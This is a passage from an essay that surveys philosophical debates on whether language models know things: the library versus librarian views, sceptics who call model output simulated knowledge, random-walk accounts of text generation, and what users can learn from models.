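However, tacit knowledge isn't knowledge in the sense this debate began with, because it needn't be true or justified. The edited model seems to have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, which nobody can know because it is false. Tacit knowledge is closer to a belief-like state that guides a range of answers. Budding offers it mainly as a way to describe, explain and change what models do, and it is useful for that whether or not we call it knowledge.

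### A library or a librarian?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) proposes that people should think of language models as a new kind of cultural and social technology, and not primarily as intelligent agents. On this view, a model is similar to a library, which has no beliefs but can still help people learn about a vast range of subjects. The question of what the model knows is then badly posed, much as it would be for the printing press.

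*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* supports the comparison by distinguishing passing on what others have found out from finding things out for oneself. People need to do both, and the two can conflict. Children often copy every step of a complicated procedure, including steps that make no difference to the result. This preserves the technique but doesn't show them why it works. They also tend to believe what others tell them until evidence directly contradicts it. The paper argues that language models are a powerful means of passing things on, but that nothing in their training is aimed at finding the truth, as perception and causal reasoning are.

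That last claim no longer describes how developers train many models. Some rewards depend on whether a program passes its tests or a calculation comes out right, which doesn't depend on what people have written. A model that runs its own code can also get evidence that contradicts its first answer. The claim is still closer to the truth for a birthplace or date that the model recalls from training.

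Lederman and Mahowald use invented names to examine the comparison between language models and libraries. Suppose a user asks a model to draw two towers out of typed characters and name them. The model calls the left one Orrin and writes that Orrin has three windows. The word "tower" in a library's books refers to towers because the people who wrote them used it that way. But no one had used "Orrin" for this tower before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from earlier text.

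A defender of the library view might say that the user supplies the reference by looking at the picture and seeing which tower the model must mean, or that the model inherits the general practice of naming things, even though this name is new. Lederman and Mahowald consider a different explanation, that the model itself intends "Orrin" to name the left tower. If so, the model is more like a librarian than a library. They treat the case only as some evidence for this explanation.

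Models can produce new proofs as well as invented names. Before October 18, 2026, no library contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. If only people can know things, nobody knew the conjecture was true when the model finished its proof. That isn't absurd, because nobody knows the result of a sum on a calculator until someone looks at the screen. But the people who later read the proof learned something that no earlier author had known. The model had done more than pass on what was in existing text, whether or not it knew what it had proved.

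### Simulated knowledge

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) are more thorough sceptics, who deny that the word "knowledge" applies to models at all. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, they test language models against the justified true belief analysis and conclude that the models fail. They call attributing human knowledge to a model a category mistake and propose a separate term, "knowledgeS" (the S stands for "simulated"), for the structured text that models produce. They worry in particular that religious readers will mistake such text for spiritual insight.

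A category mistake is an error about what sort of thing something is, as when a visitor to Oxford has seen all the colleges and asks where the university is. If attributing beliefs to a machine were a mistake of this sort, no discovery about how the machine worked could change that. Yet Krzanowski and Lipińska say that one must look at how models are built to settle the question. They also argue that belief is a mental state, and that machines have no mental states and therefore no beliefs. Anyone who thinks a model has beliefs will reject the claim that machines have no mental states, and none of the three theories of belief discussed earlier supports it without further argument.

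Krzanowski and Lipińska base their account of how models work mostly on descriptions of systems like GPT-4. They say that models rely on correlations without engaging with meaning, and that pictures and sound don't help because these are only more binary data. But the signals from a person's eyes and ears are all electrical impulses in nerves, and she can still see a dog. Whether she sees it depends on how the signals are related to the dog and what her brain does with them. Krzanowski and Lipińska set aside alternatives to the traditional analysis, though they note that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in machines. They also concede that they don't know whether a new kind of knowledge is emerging.

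Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, base their scepticism on a mathematical description of writing a text as a random walk on a graph. The points are the vocabulary, the arrows between them carry probabilities, and each step depends on the words so far.

They argue that nothing in the process of generating text aims at truth. The model follows patterns that were common in its training text, and a conclusion is just the point where it stops. It samples true and false sentences from the same probabilities.

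The description is accurate but omits most of what matters, which is how the model arrives at the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible passages of 1,000 tokens, so a model can't look up the probabilities for each one and has to compute them. One could also describe a game of chess as a path through a graph of positions, with a probability for every move a player might make, but that wouldn't show that the player wasn't thinking.

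Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. Experiments on models' activations count against this. Some features respond to whether the model recognises a name, and Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors by shifting activations. But the study that found the same components behind correct answers and some hallucinations fits the sceptics' view quite well. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the internal difference between truth and falsehood is often unreliable.

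They compare people and models at seven stages, from taking in information to making value judgements, and find a "fault line" at each. Some of the early comparisons are unfair to the models. They say that a model reading a transcript may miss sarcasm or a threat that anyone in the room would hear in the speaker's voice, but the right comparison is with a person who has only the transcript. They accept that models have improved at this but report that models usually remain below human level. They also say that splitting "therapist" into "the" and "rapist" could mislead a model. Human readers see the same letters in the same order and are rarely misled because they use the rest of the sentence, as a model's later layers also do.

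A search that finds the decree about Ciudad de la Paz can turn a wrong answer into a right one because of the decree's contents, and a Lean check can reject a bad proof. Search and other tools therefore do not always make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They can make a bad answer look better supported, as when an agent treats another model's guess as an observation, but whether they do depends on what the tool is connected to. The sceptics may still be right that the bare model knows nothing, but when it has tools, the bare model is only part of the system that people use.

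### What the user can learn

People can learn from a language model even if it knows nothing, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. If the model does know things, its users may know them too. So knowledge in one doesn't rule out knowledge in the other. Sometimes neither has any, as when a user believes a reference the model invented.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the risk "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people often treat fluent output as authoritative knowledge. But skipping the work doesn't by itself prevent knowledge. The man who asked a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower did very little work but still learned where it was.

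He did rely on the passer-by to vouch for the directions. A person who tells you something normally takes some responsibility for its being true, and you can blame her if she made it up. A model probably can't take that responsibility. Someone who thinks it can't should treat its answers more like an instrument's readings. She then needs some reason to think the instrument is accurate on her question, and its good record on other questions may not be enough.
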